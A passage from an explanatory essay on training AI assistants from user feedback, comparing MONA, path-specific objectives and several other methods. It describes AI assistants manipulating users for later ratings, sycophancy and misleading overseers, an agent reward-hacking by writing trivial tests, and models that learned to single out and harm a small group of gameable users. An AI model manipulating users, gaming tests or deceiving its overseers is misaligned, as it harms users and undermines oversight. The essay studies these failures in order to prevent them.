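Suppose the assistant tells Beth that her teacher's standards are silly. The remark annoys her slightly, which lowers the reward by 1 point now, but it makes her rate each of the next five answers 1 point higher. Ordinary training over the whole conversation gives the remark 4 points. MONA gives it −1 plus the overseer's estimate, so its total is positive only if the overseer thinks the remark was a good enough idea to add more than 1 point.

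But if the remark pleases Beth immediately, MONA may reward it too. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, and that an assistant still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that reply. MONA is relevant when developers train on whole conversations or long tasks, because in single-reply RLHF the assistant has no later reward to plan for.

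MONA's drawback is that useful plans need approval too. The assistant learns to ask a clarifying question only if the overseer values it enough to outweigh the downside of an extra turn. If the overseer doesn't understand why a question matters, the assistant won't learn to ask it.

The researchers tested MONA on tasks that didn't involve users. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. The agent trained with MONA received a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

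Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the potential loss with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't foresee its value would not have rewarded it. In January 2025, the researchers advised against training current systems with MONA because they thought those systems posed limited risks.

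MONA also conflicts with waiting for real consequences before rating an action. If approval depends on what happened after the action, the assistant can again benefit from steering events towards a good rating. The researchers report that this can bring back the multi-step tricks. A simulated outcome might be compatible with both methods, provided the assistant can't influence the simulation.

*Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed in 2022, give the assistant credit for the effects of its actions, except those that come about by changing something it should leave alone, such as the user's preferences. This doesn't limit how far ahead the assistant can plan. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the calculation would score every theory by the standards of an unconverted Bob, so converting him would no longer increase the assistant's reward.

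To calculate this, a developer has to estimate what Bob would have wanted without the assistant's influence, which nobody can observe. As with some of the standards that Carroll and colleagues examined, a tutor would get no credit for improving a student's tastes, and influence could still occur as a side effect.

### Users who are easy to please

None of these experiments followed real users for weeks. The shoppers took part in a single online study with assigned requirements. The people whose messages trained the RLHI, DRIFT and SDPO models never used those models, so nobody could ask them whether the new assistants served them better. A longer trial is feasible, since researchers have had people talk to an AI in 20 daily sessions. A trial of an essay assistant could compare students' grades on work they wrote without help, as well as their ratings of the assistant.

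The experiments also didn't include a small group of gameable users, like the 2 percent whom the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out. Suppose the pharmacist with a gambling habit receives cautious advice and replies, "I wanted support, not a lecture." The methods could respond to this differently:

| Method | What the assistant could learn from his reply |
|---|---|
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | to encourage him, unless the reward model rejects the encouraging rewrite |
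| RLHI, user-based rewards | to encourage users whose persona mentions a wish for support |
| DRIFT | to avoid the cautious advice |
| SDPO | to make the cautious words less likely |
| SLIFT | to encourage people with similar requests, if it treats his wish as optional and compatible |
| RLHS | to stay cautious, if the simulation shows him losing his job and he then regrets the plan |
| MONA | to write whatever the overseer approves of |

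These are predictions from how the methods work. A model's earlier safety training might stop it from writing the encouraging answer, and tests of DRIFT found no increase in toxic text or in compliance with harmful requests. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained could pass general safety tests while harming the users they had learned to recognise.

RLHI's personas deserve particular attention because they summarize a user's past conversations, which could contain the same clues as the notes that let those models find gameable users. Researchers could train each method in the therapy setting with 2 percent gameable users and report the results for that group separately, because such a small group barely affects the overall average.
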